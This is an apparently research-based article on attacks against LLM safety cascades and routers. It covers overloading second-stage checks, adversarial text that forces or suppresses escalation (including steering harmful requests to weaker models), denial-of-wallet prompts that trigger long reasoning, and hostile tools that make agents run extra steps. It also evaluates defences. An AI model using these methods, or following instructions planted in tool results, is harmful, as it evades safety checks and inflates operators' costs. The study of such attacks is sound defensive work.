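An operator with its own hardware also has to decide in advance how many second-stage checks per second it can handle. In an invented example, a service receives 100 ordinary requests per second and 4 of them escalate. The operator builds a second stage that can complete 5 checks per second, enough for 5% of traffic. If requests arrive at random and the time per check also varies at random, a standard result from queueing theory gives the average time from escalation to verdict:

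T = 1 / (μ − λ)

Here μ is the number of checks the second stage can complete per second, and λ is the average number of requests that reach it per second. On ordinary traffic, μ is 5 and λ is 4, so the average time is 1 / (5 − 4), or one second. The table shows what happens when attackers add requests that all escalate.

| Hostile requests per second | Hostile share | Requests reaching the second stage per second | Average time to a verdict |
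|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 4 | 1 second |
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 4.5 | 2 seconds |
| 0.9 | 0.9% | 4.9 | 10 seconds |
| 1 | 1% | 5 | no stable average |
| 11.1 | 10% | 15.1 | queue grows by about 10 requests per second |

One hostile request per second, about 1% of the traffic, uses up all the spare capacity. If 10% of the traffic is hostile, about 600 requests are waiting after one minute, and a request that arrives at that point waits two minutes. Total traffic has risen by only 11%, so the first stage may still be handling it easily.

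The formula treats the second stage as one machine that handles one request at a time. A real service has many machines and processes requests in batches, so delays stay short until the stage is near capacity. But once requests arrive faster than the stage can complete them, the queue grows in any design.

A lower escalation rate makes the second stage cheaper to build but easier to overload. Suppose Anthropic's two cascades each have twice the second-stage capacity that ordinary traffic needs. The probe cascade then has room for extra requests equal to 5.5% of ordinary traffic, and it overloads when about 5% of all traffic is hostile. The classifier cascade has room for 10% and overloads when about 9% is hostile. To withstand a hostile share of 10%, the probe cascade would need three times the capacity that ordinary traffic needs. Renting extra machines during an attack prevents a queue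 but raises the operator's costs.

Most ordinary users wouldn't notice the queue, because only 4% of their requests go into it. The users who wait tend to be those whose legitimate work resembles misuse, such as network administrators who ask about vulnerable programs.

### Failing open or failing closed

When requests wait longer than the time limit for a check, the system has to either let them through (fail open) or block them (fail closed). In the example, when 10% of traffic is hostile, 15.1 requests per second reach a stage that can check 5, so about two thirds go unchecked. If the system fails open and chooses at random which requests to check, a harmful request that escalates has about a two-in-three chance of going through without a second check. If the system fails closed, it blocks about 2.7% of ordinary requests, more than fifty times the 0.05% of live traffic that Anthropic's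 probe cascade refused.

Safety models can miss time limits even without long queues. *From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that when a safety model reasons before giving a verdict, attackers can make it many times slower, which forces the same choice as a long queue does.

Developers differ on what should happen when a check can't run. OpenAI's library of safety checks fails open by default, which means the software continues as though the check had found nothing. Developers who want an error instead have to switch on a stricter mode. For authorised cybersecurity work, OpenAI advises failing closed if a review times out or is unavailable. Anthropic's Claude Code also fails closed in auto mode. When it can't evaluate an action, it shows the user a message that it is "blocking it for safety".

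The right choice depends on what an unchecked request could do. An agent that runs commands on somebody's computer can delete files or leak passwords, so delaying a request usually does less harm than letting it through unchecked. A shop's chatbot can do little damage with one unchecked answer, and the shop loses customers whenever the chatbot stops working. The choice is hardest for a general-purpose frontier model, because most of its escalated requests are harmless but a few could help someone cause serious harm.

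### What a flag means when the traffic changes

The hostile share also determines how likely a flagged request is to be hostile. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) examines this problem in systems that search computer logs for break-ins. Its example is a small office network that produces a million log records a day. If there are two break-ins a day and each affects ten records, only one record in 50,000 is evidence of a break-in.

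He then used Bayes' theorem to calculate the probability that an alarm is genuine. Let p be the share of records that come from break-ins, d the share of those records that trigger an alarm, and f the share of harmless records that do. Then:

probability that an alarm is genuine = p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

The base-rate fallacy is judging an alarm by the detector's accuracy alone and ignoring how rare the thing it detects is. Even if the system catches every break-in and raises a false alarm on only one in 100,000 harmless records, a third of its alarms are false. At one false alarm per 1,000 harmless records, about 98% are false.

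Security teams face the same problem. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) cites measurements from a security centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01% of the alerts, or roughly 2 to 13 a day, were true attacks. Almost half of the alerts were correct detections of activity that had a legitimate business reason.

Axelsson thought that people would soon ignore a system if half its alarms were false. A cascade can tolerate a much higher share of false alarms, because its second stage is a model that checks each alarm no matter how many earlier ones were false.

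If every hostile request escalates, the hostile share of escalated requests is:

a / (a + e(1 − a))

With the probe's escalation rate of 5.5%, about 2% of escalated requests are hostile when attackers send one request in a thousand, 16% when they send one in a hundred, and 67% when they send one in ten, even though the probe and its threshold stay the same. In a similar calculation in *StepShield* (2026), a study of when to stop AI agents that misbehave, a detector with a false positive rate of 5.6% was right in about 60% of its alarms when 8.1% of the cases were bad.

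A second stage makes the final decision more reliable than the first flag, but it usually clears some dangerous cases that the first stage caught. In Claude Code's auto mode, the first stage missed 6.6% of a small set of real dangerous actions, while the two stages together missed 17%. The second stage also cut the false positive rate from 8.5% to 0.4%. If one action in a hundred were dangerous, about 10% of first-stage flags would be correct, compared with 68% of final blocks.

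In 2000, Axelsson doubted that intrusions would ever make up enough of a network's activity to change his argument. If they reached 30% or more, he wrote, the site would have "a serious problem on its hands". Attacks can reach that share more easily on a public AI service, because one person with a script can send thousands of requests.

An operator can estimate the hostile share from a change in the escalation rate. If E is the new rate and every hostile request escalates, then:

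a = (E − e) / (1 − e)

A rise in the share of requests escalated from 5.5% to 15% would suggest that attackers send about a tenth of the traffic. The second stage's verdicts help show what the attackers want. If they are seeking harmful answers, the second stage should refuse a larger share of the requests it receives. If they are running up costs with requests that the second stage clears, that share falls, from about 0.9% to 0.3% in this example. Refusals would also fall slightly as a share of all traffic, so an operator who watched only refusals would miss this kind of attack.

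However, this estimate assumes that ordinary users behave as they did before. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026), one detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless cases but 38.7% of the harder harmless ones. When 2% of cases were attacks, it gave 12.2 false alerts for every true one. The mix of harmless cases mattered as much as the share of attacks in the same study. News of a major software flaw, for instance, could prompt thousands of administrators to ask how attackers exploit it. The escalation rate would then rise and the second stage would clear almost all of their questions, as would also happen in an attack meant to run up costs.

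## Can attackers force a cheap stage to call an expensive one?

The worst-case figures in the previous section assume attackers can make all their requests escalate. In tests on serving cascades and routers, attackers who could see inside the system came close to doing so. Some attackers who couldn't see inside it still multiplied the bill, though less reliably.

### How a small change can alter the route

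Much of this research uses RouteLLM, an open-source collection of routers. Each router estimates the probability P that a strong, expensive model would answer a request better than a weak, cheap one, and compares it with a threshold α:

P ≥ α: strong model; P < α: weak model

The operator sets α by scoring a sample of typical requests and picking the value that sends the desired share to the strong model. This value depends heavily on the sample. Shafran, Schuster and colleagues (2025) found in *Rerouting LLM Routers* that thresholds based on chat conversations sent about 98% of multiple-choice and school maths questions to the strong model, which left almost no saving even without an attack.

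If a router uses a fixed threshold and most scores lie close to it, an attacker can trigger the expensive model with a tiny change in the score. One RouteLLM router scores each question by looking up similar past questions and checking which model did better on them. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) attacked this router in *RerouteGuard* and raised its average score by only 0.016. This moved 90% of the easier maths questions across the threshold of about 0.23.

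An attacker can force a serving cascade to call its expensive model by making the decision module reject a good answer from the cheap model, or by making the cheap model give a bad answer, which the module then correctly rejects. A more accurate decision module doesn't help in the second case, because it is supposed to escalate wrong answers. Attacks can also use images. In *Forced Deferral*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) altered images to make the cheap model less confident, so that the cascade passed the request to the expensive one.

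Attacks of this kind are older than language-model cascades. In 2021, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described sponge examples, inputs designed to make a neural network use as much energy and time as possible. That year, Sanghyun Hong and colleagues published slowdown attacks on early-exit networks, which have extra outputs partway through their layers and stop at the first one with high enough confidence, much like a cascade inside one model. Small changes to an image kept confidence low at the early exits, so the network ran nearly all its layers and lost most of the time savings.

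### Attacks on a whole cascade

Sun and colleagues ran the broadest tests on serving cascades, covering 9 datasets, 12 language models and 33 cascade configurations. They attacked the cascades by adding a short piece of text to each request. In the white-box tests, the attacker had full access to the cheap model and the decision module. To cause wrong answers, the attacker tried to make the cascade stop wherever the cheap model was already wrong. To raise costs, the attacker tried to make it escalate every request.

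The table gives results for a two-stage cascade on SQuAD 2.0, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. The cost measure counts each output token as three input tokens, multiplies the total by the model's size and adjusts for the length of the request.

| Setting | Correct answers | Requests escalated | Token cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 84% | 42% | 102 |
| Random added text | 68.5% | 77.5% | 215 |
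| Attack aimed at wrong answers | 16% | 26% | 61 |
| Attack aimed at cost | 66% | 91% | 255 |
| Strong model alone, no attack | 86.5% | 100% | 277 |

The attack aimed at cost raised token cost by as much as 148.9%, the largest increase in the study. Across ten tests of two-stage cascades, the increase in token cost ranged from 26% to 149%, with a median of about 53%. Running time rose most, by 108.9%, on a task in which the model had to write a sentence containing given words, where the average went from 2.0 to 4.2 seconds.

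In all ten tests, the attacked cascade still cost less than sending every unmodified request to the strong model, though on SQuAD 2.0 the attack removed 87% of the saving. The percentages also depend on how often the cascades escalated ordinary requests. They already sent 37% to 67% of these to the strong model, which left little scope for the attack to raise the cost. The cost of a cascade that normally escalates 5% could rise far more, as the worst-case multiplier in the previous section implies.

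An attacker needs no knowledge of the system to use random text, yet on SQuAD 2.0 it caused about three quarters of the cost increase that the white-box attack achieved. In the other nine tests, its share ranged from 31% to 89%. This may be partly because the cheap models were poor at ignoring irrelevant words. They were GPT-2, from 2019, and a version of Qwen2.5 with 3 billion weights. A current small model might ignore such words better.

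When Sun and colleagues attacked only the cheap model, the cost on SQuAD 2.0 rose to 243, almost as high as the 255 they reached by attacking the decision module as well. In a three-stage cascade, the cost rose by 88% when they targeted the first decision and by 120% when they targeted the second, which controls access to the most expensive model.

The study's largest relative loss of accuracy was 84.6%, in a three-stage cascade whose share of correct answers fell from 81% to 12.5%. That cascade's cost also fell by about a third, because the cascade accepted more wrong answers from its cheap stages. An operator therefore wouldn't suffer the study's worst accuracy loss and worst cost increase together. But the attack aimed at cost also reduced accuracy somewhat. On SQuAD 2.0, only 66% of answers were correct even though the strong model handled 91% of requests, probably because the added text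 caused errors in that model too.

### When the attacker can't see inside

An outsider can develop an attack on one system and try it on another, as Sun and colleagues did with cascades built from different models, including commercial ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Accuracy fell by 17% to 25% in the commercial cascades. In one that used GPT-3.5 Turbo first and a version of GPT-4o second, it fell from 93.5% to 76%.

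These tests don't show that an outsider can raise a cascade's costs. In the study's tables, the attack lowered the commercial cascades' costs by 10% to 45%, although the researchers write that it raised them. Costs also fell in most of the open-source cascades but rose in a few, by 59% in one case. Costs probably fell because all the attacks in these tables aimed to cause wrong answers, which works best when the request stays with the cheap model. The study has no table for an attack designed to raise costs and transferred to a new cascade. In another set of tests, the attacker could query the components and see their outputs but not their weights. This attack was only slightly weaker than the white-box one, but it still required more access than a customer of a finished product would have.

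The evidence is better for routers. Zhang and colleagues tested four RouteLLM routers that chose between GPT-4o and the weaker open model Mixtral 8x7B, with thresholds that sent half of ordinary requests to each. The table shows how often an attack changed which model received a school maths question. The first two result columns cover questions that would have gone to the weak model without the attack, and the last two cover those that would have gone to the strong one.

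| Router | Weak to strong, attacker sees scores | Weak to strong, no access | Strong to weak, attacker sees scores | Strong to weak, no access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small text classifier | 99% | 90% | 74% | 39% |
| Model that learns which questions suit which model | 99% | 63% | 95% | 77% |
| Comparison with similar past questions | 90% | 79% | 71% | 18% |
| Language model that rates difficulty | 86% | 41% | 10% | 30% |

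No router was the weakest on all three sets of questions. When the attacker could see the scores, the success rate against the small classifier and the comparison with past questions was close to 90% or higher on every set. The rate for the second router in the table stayed below 70% on general multiple-choice questions, but almost every attack on it succeeded on maths questions.

The figures for attackers with no access are probably too high for a true outsider, because the researchers used the same four routers to prepare that attack. The figures also understate how much an attack could raise costs, because half of ordinary requests already went to the strong model, so even a perfect attack could only double its share.

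Shafran and colleagues tried their attack on commercial routers in 2024. They prepared 40 different inputs using open-source routers and sent them to each service along with 72 ordinary questions:

- Unify sent about half of the ordinary questions to the strong model. The attack moved between 79% and 91% of the rest there as well, and the bill rose by a factor of about 1.7.
- NotDiamond was more robust, and the attack moved only 15% to 21% of the questions that would have gone to the weak model. However, the router already sent 82% of ordinary questions to the strong one, so it had less of a saving to lose.
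- OpenRouter sent 96% of ordinary questions to a cheap model. Nine of the 40 inputs moved every question to GPT-4o and increased the bill more than eightfold, from $0.03 to $0.25. The other 31 had no effect.

An attacker picking at random from the 40 inputs would have raised OpenRouter's average bill two- to threefold. But an attacker who can tell which model answered, from the price, delay or style, can keep reusing an input that works. These services have probably changed since 2024, but the threat remains. Tang and colleagues (2026) report in *Route to Rome Attack* that an attack developed without access to the target made both open-source and commercial routers choose expensive models significantly more often.

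Some of these attackers may just want better answers. If an application's operator charges a flat price per request that is below the strong model's price, a customer who forces escalation gets the strong model at a discount and the operator pays the difference. Shafran and colleagues call this arbitrage. It is only worthwhile if the added text doesn't spoil the answer, and in their tests it mostly didn't. On school maths questions, the share of correct answers rose from 44–50% to 63–67%, because the strong model was much better at maths.

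### Keeping a hard request with the weak model

Suppressing escalation saves the operator money but gives the user a worse answer. The user may not notice, since a weak model's wrong answer can look as confident as a correct one. Because the harm falls on whoever sent the request, an attacker must alter somebody else's request, for example by intercepting it, unless the aim is to get a harmful answer from a weaker model.

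In seven of the eight comparisons in the table above, Zhang and colleagues found it harder to push questions towards the weak model than to force escalation. Across all their tests, most success rates were below 60%. Some attacks on the language-model router had the opposite effect. When the researchers tried to push general multiple-choice questions towards the weak model, its share of those questions fell from 50% to 32.5%.

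According to the researchers, extra text, especially text with rare words, makes a request look more complicated. An attacker who can only add text can easily make a simple question look hard, but the reverse is more difficult because the hard parts of a question remain. This explanation also fits the tests by Sun and colleagues, in which random text increased escalation in every two-stage cascade.

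When suppression works, it can greatly reduce accuracy. On the router in the second row of the table, it cut the share of correct maths answers from 38% to 15% when the attacker could see the scores. In a serving cascade, an attacker can also target the decision module directly. On SQuAD 2.0, the attack aimed at wrong answers cut escalation from 42% to 26%, and most of the errors never reached the strong model.

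### Detecting an attack before it reaches the router

A defence must be cheap to run, or it uses up the router's savings. Zhang and colleagues built a detector from a small text model and placed it in front of the router. The detector compares each new request with four ordinary ones and classifies each pair as the same kind or different. It blocks the request if it classifies at least three of the pairs as different.

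The detector takes about 0.009 seconds per request, while the four routers take between 0.04 and 8 seconds. It recognised nearly all the attacks in the main tests. Those attack texts were new to it, but they came from the same three methods as its training examples, so the result is weak evidence of how it would handle a new kind of attack.

Comparing requests in pairs was important because a version that judged each request alone flagged more than 85% of the normal multiple-choice and maths questions, though it did well on open-ended ones. Having all four routers vote on each request gave no protection, because the same attack fooled most of them at once.

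The researchers also tested attacks adapted to the detector. An attacker who could see only its scores never succeeded. One with full access to its weights forced escalation in 26% to 32% of attempts, compared with 86% to 99% without the detector. Keeping the weights secret therefore makes the detector more effective, but an operator who installs a public copy can't do that.

The detector's main drawback is false alarms. The paper puts the average false positive rate below 2.5% in one place and below 4% in another. On more than 11,000 questions that really were difficult, the detector was right 96% of the time, so it would have blocked about 4% of the requests for which the operator keeps a strong model. If 1% of traffic is hostile and the false positive rate is 2.5%, about 70% of blocked requests will come from honest users. Shafran and colleagues mention a gentler option for their own filter,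 which is to send flagged requests to the weak model. Honest users then still get an answer, and flagged attacks don't reach the strong model.

Simpler filters look for text that seems unnatural. Shafran and colleagues tested one that flags text with high perplexity, meaning text to which a language model assigns low probability. For one router, the filter caught 97% of attacked requests and wrongly flagged 3% of normal ones. After they changed the attack to produce text with lower perplexity, the filter caught none, and the attack still worked about as well as before.

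Sun and colleagues found a similar trade-off with three filters. One compares the number of characters with the number of tokens. At its strongest setting, it stopped about 80% of attacks but interfered with 45.5% of harmless requests. Another, which looks for unusual patterns of characters, interfered with only 6.5% of harmless requests at its strongest setting but stopped only about a quarter of attacks.

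An operator can also make the router rely less on the user's text. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) recommends basing the choice of model on information that the application controls, such as the type of task or the customer's account, rather than on the user's text alone. This makes the choice less precise, because two requests of the same type can differ greatly in difficulty. The paper also warns about routers that learn from their own past decisions. An attacker who sends enough requests may be able to bias the next version of such a router, and the bias would remain after the attack ended.

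### What carries over to safety cascades

All these attacks targeted routers and serving cascades. Shafran and colleagues suggest that a similar attack might steer harmful content away from the model best able to recognise it, but they left that for future work. The results still offer some guidance for safety cascades, which also compare a score with a threshold. However, someone who wants a harmful answer usually has to avoid escalation instead of forcing it.

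Attackers find it hard to stop routers from escalating, but this is only mildly reassuring for safety cascades. Extra text tends to make a question look harder, but it doesn't necessarily make it look more harmful. The attacks tested on routers also had to leave the original question intact, whereas someone seeking a harmful answer can reword the whole request. However, operators of commercial safety cascades keep their classifiers private and don't show users the scores, and the attacks on routers were generally weaker without that information.

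Sun and colleagues derive a formula for how much accuracy a cascade gives up compared with its strongest model. For two stages, it is:

extra errors = s × (error rate of the cheap stage − error rate of the expensive stage)

Here s is the share of requests that the cheap stage settles, and both error rates are measured on those requests. For harmful requests in a safety cascade, s is the share that the first stage clears, and the first stage's error rate on them is 100% because clearing a harmful request is always an error. With the recall figures used earlier, 99% for the first stage and 95% for the second, the extra misses are 0.95% of harmful requests. If an adaptive attack raises s to 20%, the extra misses rise to 19%.

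Attacks on routers and serving cascades can also affect safety. Sun et al. and Zhang et al. both found that steering harmful requests to a weaker model could make jailbreaks more successful.

An attacker who wants to waste a safety cascade's resources has an easier task and may not need any special text. A script that asks ordinary questions about computer security would be enough against OpenAI's topic filter. A detector trained to spot strange text wouldn't flag these questions, because they contain nothing strange.

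## What is denial of wallet, and can a screening model stop it?

The term "denial of wallet" comes from cloud computing and describes attacks that make a victim pay for large amounts of computation. An attacker can do this to a provider that uses a cascade by sending a request that takes the expensive model a very long time to answer, even if every stage handles the request correctly.

### From serverless computing to language models

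In serverless computing, a cloud company runs a customer's code whenever a request arrives, starts as many copies as the traffic needs and charges for the time they run. *Denial of Wallet* (Kelly, Glavin and Barrett, 2021) defined the attack as deliberately triggering such code on a massive and continual scale until the bills exhaust the victim's finances. The application stays online during a flood of requests because the cloud company adds capacity, which the application's owner pays for.

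The attack had earlier names, such as "financial exhaustion attack" and "denial of capital". One of the first publications to call it denial of wallet was a report on serverless risks by OWASP, an organisation that publishes widely used lists of software security risks. In 2021 Kelly and colleagues knew of no publicly recorded case, so they worked out what an attack might look like. One possibility was a "leech", a program that triggers the victim's code slowly enough to pass for real users and runs indefinitely. In their example, a company uses a leech against a start-up that threatens its business. The start-up sees its usage grow and borrows money to expand, then can't repay the loans when the fake users disappear.

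They also saw a problem with the obvious defence, which is to limit running time or the number of requests. A limit keeps the bill down, but once an attacker has used up the allowance, real users can't get service either, and the attack becomes an ordinary denial of service.

Research on the subject remained sparse. *A Comprehensive Review of Denial of Wallet Attacks in Serverless Architectures* (2025) started with only 30 separate publications, before checking them for relevance. By then the term had spread to language models. OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* covers applications that let users run a model excessively and without control. The harms it lists include outages, financial losses, theft of a model by copying its behaviour and, according to SC Media's *OWASP warns of ‘unbounded consumption’ risks in AI models*, denial of wallet.

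### Who has to pay for the attack to make sense

An attacker who pays list price for every token bears the cost of the attack. On Claude Fable 5.2, 20,000 tokens of pointless output cost 80 cents. *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) points out that such an attacker gains only if the damage is worth more than the tokens. The attack would have to do some other harm, such as slowing the service for everyone else.

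The attack makes more sense when somebody else pays:

| How the attacker reaches the model | What extra tokens cost the attacker | Who pays for them |
|---|---|---|
| Account with a charge per token | List price | The attacker |
| Flat subscription | Nothing, up to the message limit | The AI provider |
| Free tier | Nothing | The company that offers it |
| A business's public chatbot | Nothing | The business |
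| Stolen key | Nothing | The key's owner |
| Content that somebody else's agent reads | Only the cost of hosting the content | The agent's owner |

Subscriptions usually limit the number of messages, not the amount of computation, so a subscriber who wants to run up the provider's costs tries to make each message use as much computation as possible.

A thief with a stolen key can run up a large bill without special prompts, just by sending ordinary requests at full speed. Thieves usually want the model's answers or want to sell access, but the key's owner gets the bill. In *LLMjacking* (2024), the cloud security company Sysdig described thieves who took cloud credentials from a system with a known software flaw and used them to reach AI models. Sysdig estimated that such an attack could cost the victim more than $46,000 a day, which is a worst case based on the account's usage limits, not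 an actual bill.

### Long hidden reasoning

Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Users may never see most of this text, but the provider has to generate every token. Its length depends on how hard the question is for the model, so a prompt of a few dozen words can trigger very long reasoning.

*ReasoningBomb* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to write short prompts that keep other models reasoning for as long as possible. It tested the prompts on ten models, including versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini from 2025. The most effective prompts produced an average of 18,759 tokens each. At Fable 5.2's list price, that much output would cost 75 cents, so 27 such prompts would cost about $20. A provider's own costs are probably lower, but a subscriber who sends such prompts could still cost it far more than a $20 monthly fee.

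Studies of these attacks usually report an amplification factor, which is the computation an attack causes divided by a baseline. The factor depends heavily on the baseline. The attack prompts produced 16 times as many tokens as short factual questions, 4.4 times as many as a set of everyday reasoning questions, and only 1.6 times as many as problems from a mathematics competition. The paper's main figure of six to seven uses the average of the factual and reasoning questions as its baseline. For a version with prompts of about 60 tokens, the paper also reports a factor of 287, which is the length of the output divided by the length of the prompt. This factor is a poor measure of the damage, because a shorter prompt raises it even if the output stays the same.

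The most important comparison for defence is with competition problems, which are legitimate questions but produced almost two thirds as many tokens as the attack. A provider that wants to serve mathematicians has to accept requests this expensive.

Liu and colleagues also simulated a server that received a mixture of simple factual questions and hostile prompts. When 10% of requests were hostile and answers could run to about 32,000 tokens, the hostile ones took up 64% of the computing time. The server completed only half as many ordinary requests per minute as before. If a is the hostile share and a hostile request takes r times as long as an ordinary one, the hostile share of computing time is:

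a × r / (a × r + 1 − a)

If a is 10%, a 64% hostile share of computing time means that r was about 16. Limiting answers to about 4,000 tokens reduced that share to 27%, but a limit that low would also cut off many useful answers.

Unlike a commercial service, this server handled one request at a time, so everyone had to wait behind each hostile prompt. Wang and colleagues tested an attack of this kind on vLLM, a common program for running language models, which starts a waiting request as soon as another one finishes. Even when half to three quarters of the requests were hostile, ordinary users waited at most 5.7% longer for the first token, and later tokens arrived about 7% more slowly. Delays become much worse if the hostile requests fill the server's memory, because new requests then can't start. Even without delays, the provider pays for the wasted tokens.

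### What it costs to find an expensive prompt

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkTrap*, measured how much an outsider would spend to find such a prompt. They searched for prompts on eight models, using only the length of each answer as a guide, and capped answers at 4,096 tokens. Reaching the cap took between 10,000 and 100,000 tokens of searching, which cost about 2 cents for the open model DeepSeek R1 and 44 cents for one of OpenAI's models. Several of the open models were available on free tiers, where the search would cost nothing.

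The study gives output lengths as a share of the 4,096-token limit, not as a multiple of ordinary use, so it offers no amplification factor to compare with the others. Prompts found on one model also worked on models trained on the same set of example answers but mostly failed on unrelated ones. An attacker may therefore have to repeat the search when a provider replaces its model, though at these prices that is only a small obstacle.

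Li and colleagues also report that five to ten hostile prompts a minute cut a service's output to as little as 1% of normal. They measured this on their own servers, not on a commercial service. One server, with four consumer graphics cards, slowed down noticeably even when they limited answers to 256 tokens. Ten such answers a minute come to about 43 tokens per second, which would be a very light load for a large provider. The attack is therefore a concern for organisations that run a model on a few machines of their own, but the result doesn't show that one person could stop ChatGPT this way.

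They tried two defences. The first stopped any answer that kept repeating the same short sequences of tokens, but it helped only a little because the answers repeated the same ideas in different words. The second generated about 1,000 tokens for each request before sending it to the back of the queue. This kept the service running against a single attacker but slowed down legitimate users who needed long answers. It would work less well against many attackers at once, and it doesn't reduce the bill if the hostile request eventually finishes.

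### Chains of tool calls

A limit on answer length caps the cost of a single answer, but an AI agent can generate dozens of answers for one task. Each time the agent uses a tool, such as a search engine or a database, the model processes the result and generates another answer that sets the next step. An attacker who controls one of those tools can use its results to trigger more steps, and the agent's owner pays for each one.

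Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Max Tokens*, tested a hostile tool that made an agent call it repeatedly and write a lot of text each time before the tool returned the correct result, so the user still usually got a right answer. On six open models and two sets of tasks, agents completed between 76% and 96% of tasks under attack, compared with 84% to 100% when the tool was not hostile.

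The amplification factor is the number of output tokens a task takes under attack divided by the number it takes with a harmless tool. The study's largest factor was 658, for Mistral Large, whose output rose from 87 tokens to 57,255. But 57,255 was the lowest output under attack in all twelve tests. The highest was 90,298 tokens, on another model, where the factor was only 95 because the task took 950 tokens without the attack. At Fable 5.2's output price, the output from these two attacks would cost $2.29 and $3.61 per task.

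Other work on the same server ran at about half its usual speed during the attack. However, Zhou and colleagues used a simulated agent with ready-made tool results and tasks that needed only one tool. Real agents may give up sooner, or their owners may notice the delay.

### Why re-reading tool results is so expensive

An agent's input can grow even faster than its output. A language model keeps no record of earlier calls, so the agent's software normally resends the whole conversation each time, including every tool result. The owner pays for each result again on every later call.

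Let P be the number of tokens at the start, T the number that each tool result adds, and N the number of calls to the model. The first call reads P tokens, the second reads P + T, the third reads P + 2T, and the last reads P + (N − 1)T. Leaving out the model's own output, the total is:

total input = N × P + T × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + (N − 1)) = N × P + T × N(N − 1)/2

The second term grows with the square of the number of calls. Suppose an agent starts with 2,000 tokens, makes 20 calls and receives 5,000 tokens from each tool call. The starting text accounts for 20 × 2,000 = 40,000 tokens and the tool results for 5,000 × 190 = 950,000, for a total of 990,000. With 40 calls, the total would be almost 4 million. If the model read each result only once, the total for 20 calls would be 135,000.

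At Fable 5.2's input price, 990,000 tokens cost $7.92. Discounts for input that the provider has already processed can reduce this considerably, but the discounted part still grows with the square of the number of calls. An agent on a long task has this problem even without an attack. An attacker only has to make the results longer or keep the agent running to increase the cost.

### How large the damage was in practice

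Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, studied what happens when an attacker controls the results of a tool that the agent's owner has already approved. The attacker can't change the user's task or the agent's settings, and doesn't have the owner's key. The main experiment covered 243 sessions, including ordinary ones for comparison, on six model families.

In the worst session, the model read 14,293 times as many input tokens in total as it had read in its first call. Almost any long session has a high factor when its total is compared with its first call. The 20-call example above has a factor of 495, even though it contains no attack. In the study's ordinary sessions, the median factor ranged from 1 to 55 depending on the model, and one session reached 209.

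The amounts of money were much smaller than the factor suggests. The researchers could calculate a price for 69 attack sessions and nine ordinary ones. The most expensive attack session cost $3.40 and the median cost 72 cents, while no ordinary session cost more than 2.5 cents. The largest attack bill was about 136 times the largest ordinary one, but even this comparison isn't exact, because the ordinary sessions involved a different task.

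In a further test, agents carried out the same kind of task in exactly four steps, with either hostile or honest tool results. The hostile sessions cost between 0.88 and 1.31 times as much as the honest ones, so most of the damage in the main experiment seems to have come from making the agent take more steps, not from the extra text in each result. The amount of input also rose closely in line with the number of steps. On Llama 3.3 70B, an attack that returned a lot of text immediately always ended within two steps and averaged a factor of 23, while one that started with small results and increased them later averaged 386.

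The factors in this section measure quite different things:

| Study | Factor | What it compares | Size of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 6–7 | Output, with the average for two sets of ordinary questions | 17,000 to 19,000 output tokens |
| Liu and colleagues | 287 | Output, with the attacker's prompt | About 17,000 output tokens |
| Zhou and colleagues | 658 | Output, with the same task and an honest tool | 57,255 output tokens |
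| Zhang and colleagues | 14,293 | All input in a session, with the first call's input | At most $3.40 per session |
| Zhang and colleagues | 0.88–1.31 | Cost of a session, with an honest session of equal length | Four steps |

The last column is more useful to an operator than the second. A single $3.40 session is a nuisance, but if a popular tool turns hostile and 10,000 agents use it in a day, their owners could lose up to $34,000 in total.

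### Why a screen for harmful content misses these requests

The first stage of a safety cascade gives a logic puzzle or a search for a company report a low score and lets it through, because the content is harmless. The classifier is working correctly, since the harm comes from the cost of the work. Better training on weapons or hacking wouldn't change the score.

Zhou and colleagues gave two safety classifiers the full record of each attacked session, and each classifier flagged less than 3% of the sessions. The agent's own model did no better when asked whether the agent's behaviour looked suspicious. In these sessions, the agent followed the tool's instructions and finished the task with a correct answer.

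Liu and colleagues tested a screen built to detect this attack. It combined a filter for unnatural text with a language model that judged whether a prompt seemed designed to cause excessive reasoning. The screen flagged 0.2% of the attack prompts. Adding a check on the first 2,000 tokens of output raised this to 1.6%, but the same checks flagged 1.1% of real competition mathematics problems.

A serving cascade or router can even add to the damage, because it may send a time-consuming puzzle to the strongest model, which costs the most per token.

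### What a screen that predicts cost would need

A screen against denial of wallet would have to estimate how much work a request will cause before the model does most of it. Liu and colleagues built such a predictor, although they used it to train their attack. It is a small neural network that predicts the length of the answer from an open model's activations at the end of the prompt. Like an activation probe, it needs no generated text, and it takes about 0.2 milliseconds.

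Its predictions had a correlation of 0.75 with the real answer lengths on the training prompts and 0.56 on new ones, where they accounted for roughly a third of the variation in length. Given two new prompts, it picked the one with the longer answer 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers left out answers that reached the 16,384-token limit, which are the ones a cost screen most needs to predict. A provider could train a predictor on far more data from its own model, so better accuracy may be possible.

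Even a perfect cost predictor couldn't tell which requests are hostile. If 1% of requests are attacks and 5% of the legitimate ones are just as expensive, a screen that blocks every expensive request stops all the attacks but also blocks about five legitimate requests for each attack. A cost screen therefore needs a milder response, such as less reasoning time or a cheaper model, and data on the account's other activity. One hard puzzle is normal, but a free account that sends hundreds and never follows up on the answers is suspicious.

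Predicting a request's cost in advance also fails when an attacker controls a tool the agent uses. The user's request is legitimate and looks cheap, but the tool later returns content that is expensive to process. The software that runs the agent therefore has to check the cost again before each call to the model.

### Spending limits and the work they interrupt

Zhang and colleagues built such a check. It needs no AI model and takes a few millionths of a second, far less than any screening model. It stops a session when the next call would break one of four limits, which had these values at the middle of three settings:

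| What it limits | Middle setting |
|---|---|
| Size of the prompt | 20,000 tokens per call and 50,000 per session |
| Growth since the last call | 10,000 tokens, or three times the first prompt if growth exceeds 2,000 tokens |
| Tool use | Five steps in a row with tool calls, three calls per step and 15 calls in total |
| Spending | $0.10 per session |

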